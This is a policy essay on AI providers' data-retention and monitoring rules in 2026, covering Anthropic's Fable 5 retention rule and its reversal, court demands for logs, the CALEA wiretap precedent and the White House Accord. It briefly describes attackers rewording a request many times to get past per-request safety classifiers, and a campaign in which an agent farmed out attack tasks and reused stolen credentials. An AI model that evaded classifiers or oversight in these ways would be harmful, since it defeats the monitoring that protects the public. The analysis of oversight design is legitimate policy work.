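Before June 2026, many businesses used Claude under "zero data retention", a promise that Anthropic would delete their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it required all business customers using that model to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. This rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

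The security argument for retaining requests is sound. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in a hundred, and an attacker rewords the same request 300 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A provider that deletes each request after checking it has no record of the earlier attempts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each request in such a campaign can look harmless.

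Customers disliked the data retention rule at once. On June 10, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was restricting its employees' use of the model because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The article also says that many businesses turned the model down. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, adds that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt it. Nobody has published a count, so the size of the loss is unknown.

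Anthropic had expected something like this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published three days after the launch, said the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Its August risk report called the rule essential but a risk to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

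On August 19, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), from Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, reaffirmed the zero-retention promise that Anthropic had withdrawn. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The next day, the press reported that Anthropic would let customers keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud storage. Anthropic announced this on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

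Anthropic had been working on the change for months with over 100 customers, according to a source quoted by 93.5 The Lloyd, so OpenAI alone does not explain it. Anthropic also kept some retention, and its *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default for the company's most capable models in November. The two companies have arrived at similar designs.

| | Who stores the text | Who can read it | Who gets the alert |
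|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's June rule** | Anthropic, for 30 days | Automated systems; approved Anthropic staff if something is flagged | Anthropic |
| **Enterprise Frontier Safeguards** | The customer, if it chooses | Automated systems; the customer's staff | The customer |
| **Private Safety Processing** | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Automated systems; the customer's staff | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the type and severity |

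The weak point is the period before the new system was ready. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention, and the system did not reach public beta until late November. Classifiers still checked each request as it arrived, but for these customers Anthropic gave up the monitoring across requests over time that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Most attackers probably don't work at large regulated companies, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

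In the new designs, software has to decrypt text to scan it, so a promise that staff can't read the text is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. When the comparison article was published, neither company had explained in detail how its scanning works, published an independent audit, or said exactly what counts as unsafe. Grimmelmann anticipated this problem in an account of software as a regulator, pointing out that the people it regulates may have no reasonable way to find out where it draws the line between permitted and forbidden behaviour.

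### When a court wants the logs

Customers also have reason to prefer that no log exists because a court can demand it. In 2025, a judge hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. According to Dataconomy, the order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called it "a sweeping and unnecessary demand". The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

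A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that keeping no logs is safest. The publishers could reply that the logs might show whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted that evidence. Both are right, and the hotel chain with a recruitment log is in the same position as OpenAI.

Moving the logs to the customer's storage may not end legal demands for them, because a litigant can go to the customer directly. In American civil cases, parties must also produce documents within their "control", which can include documents that somebody else stores. If Anthropic's software reads a bank's logs every day, a plaintiff might argue that Anthropic has some control over them. I know of no reason to expect courts to settle this quickly, and neither company has addressed it.

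### What business buyers will pay for

Commerce also creates demand for features that help with oversight. Suppose a company spends $40,000 a month on model use and wants to split the bill among five departments. Its harness has to label every call with an agent and a department. An auditor can later use the same labels to find out which agent acted, even though the company added them only for accounting.

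Buyers have similar reasons to pay for some other records, but not for everything an investigator needs.

| Record | Why a business would pay for it | What an outside investigator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cost by agent and department | To divide the bill | Which agent ran, and when |
| Log-ins and permissions | To remove staff who leave, and pass security reviews | Who could have acted |
| Approvals for particular actions | To support an insurance claim or defend a lawsuit | Whether the action broke a rule |
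| Blocked attempts and retries | To fix faults, though the record may embarrass the company | Signs that an agent tried to get around a check |
| A label telling outsiders that they face an agent | Little, if websites then block it | Whom to contact |

The index offers some support for this pattern. Developers document at least one business compliance standard for 25 of the 30 products, such as SOC 2, under which an outside accountant examines a company's security controls. They refer to an AI safety framework for only 15. The compliance standards exist because large buyers ask for them, but they cover general security and reveal little about how an agent behaves.

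Demand doesn't reliably lead developers to provide even the useful records. Twelve products offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. The business platforms also have the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat applications. Their customers may see more information privately, but that doesn't help the people the customers' agents deal with.

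### Lessig's prediction

Lessig predicted that commerce would make the internet easier to regulate without anyone requiring it. Sellers want to know who is buying and whether they will pay, so they would build ways to identify buyers, which governments could then use.

The prediction is about half right for agents. Companies wanted a common way to connect agents to their systems, and 20 of the 30 products now support MCP, though no law required them to. MCP's authorization rules can tie a tool call to a user. Large banks already monitor staff and wanted to monitor agents too, so they helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which no law required either.

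But regulability is about control by outside authorities, and these buyers mostly wanted control for themselves. Whether the public gains depends on the customer. A bank's supervisors can examine its records, including these logs, so Lessig's second step works well there. A small marketing firm has no such supervisor. If it uses agents to post fake reviews, the logs are in its own cloud account and nobody else knows to ask for them.

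Alerts raise the same problem. An alert that goes only to the company reaches the right people when an employee steals data with an agent or the agent exceeds its instructions, but not when the company itself is the culprit. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem and can act against the account. Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to customers with zero retention, which leaves some protection, but alerts about patterns that appear only over several weeks go to the customer.

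Developers can usually be expected to keep features that help customers supervise their own agents. Features that mainly protect outsiders need another source of support, usually law.

### A precedent from the telephone network

American telephone companies faced this problem in the early 1990s. For decades, police with a court order could have a technician attach a recorder to a suspect's line at the local exchange. Digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones made that harder, because a call no longer had to travel along one known wire. The law already required carriers to help with a tap, but it did not require them to build networks that could be tapped. The FBI told Congress that new technology was obstructing court orders, though civil liberties groups questioned how often this happened. The market would not have solved the problem, because no subscriber would choose a carrier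 for being easy to tap.

In October 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It required carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's calls, along with the numbers dialled, and deliver them to an agency with legal authority. The government could not dictate equipment design. Industry bodies wrote technical standards, and a carrier that followed them complied with the law. Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment, and courts could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day. The Act also required a carrier employee to take part in activating a tap inside the carrier's premises, so that an agency could not switch one on by itself. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended these duties to broadband providers and many internet phone services.

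CALEA achieved its own aim. Carriers built a feature their customers didn't want and have kept it for three decades. Every competitor had the same duty, so none lost business by complying.

Intruders could also exploit the feature. Greece had no CALEA, but its mobile operators used switches with similar interception functions. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's switches and used those functions to copy the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not installed the separate program for managing and recording lawful taps, so its switches could intercept calls without the audit record that should have been kept.

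In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of several American carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered taps. US agencies confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information covered by law-enforcement requests. CALEA did not cause the break-ins, which relied largely on ordinary security weaknesses, but a system that shows whom the government is watching is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

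The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. Carriers objected, and the commission withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership. Carriers must still provide the access for law enforcement that CALEA requires.

The comparison with agents is limited because CALEA gives the state access to live conversations, whereas an audit record only has to be available afterwards. This makes safer designs possible. A legislature could require companies to keep agent logs under their own keys and give an outside party the latest hash, without giving any agency permanent access. Anthropic's September change is similarly safer than its June rule, because it would be harder for thieves to steal everything from many customers' separate stores than from one central store. The scanning software that can read all those stores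 would still need very careful protection.

### The White House Accord

The United States has not adopted a law like CALEA for AI. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation built on internal controls and independent audits. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

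The Accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Readers can use the last two columns below to judge the results.

| Deadline | Commitment | What would only announce it | What would show that the company kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A press release naming its head | Authority to stop a run, and a record of when the team used it |
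| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | A signed contract | A published scope, and findings that the company can't edit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | A list of plans | Dates met, and reasons given for those missed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | A policy document | The share of agent runs that the controls covered, including internal tests |
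| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | A date and an agenda | A decision that changed a release or a budget |

The dates are an improvement, and so is the largest American developers' decision to accept them together. Anthropic worried in August that competitors would not follow. The joint commitment only partly addresses that worry, because Microsoft, Amazon, Perplexity and the Chinese developers have not signed it.

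The auditing commitment is the most important and the least specified. The companies must hire an auditor by December 31, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline to finish. Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026) reports that the auditors' reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. The reports could help directors who want to restrain management, but outsiders don't get to read them.

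Two commentators from the auditing business have called for rules on who may do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both have an interest in strict entry rules, which would favour established firms, but their concern is well founded because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress addressed the same problem in financial auditing by creating a public board to inspect audit firms. The Accord needs an equivalent, or at least a published standard that outsiders can use to check an audit.

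An audit's scope will matter as much as the auditor's independence. METR investigated the July incident carefully, but the agreed terms excluded OpenAI's own response to the alerts. An auditor under the Accord could likewise examine a model without looking at the harness, the credentials or the logs. A useful audit would let the auditor pick a sample of agent runs without advance notice and try to trace each one from the person who authorized it to its effects.

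The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on these companies, since the government showed in June that it can shut down a model with one letter. That threat could make them meet their deadlines. It is less likely to get the audits published, because officials can get the information privately.

A commitment is easiest to believe after a company has kept it despite a delayed release or a lost customer, for example. Anthropic's June rule met that standard for less than three months. Anthropic could now show whether the safeguard survives by publishing the share of business traffic to its most capable models that it monitors across sessions. If that share rises as the temporary zero-retention arrangement ends, the safeguard will have survived by moving to the customers' storage. Anthropic will have exempted the customers who objected most if it keeps extending the arrangement.
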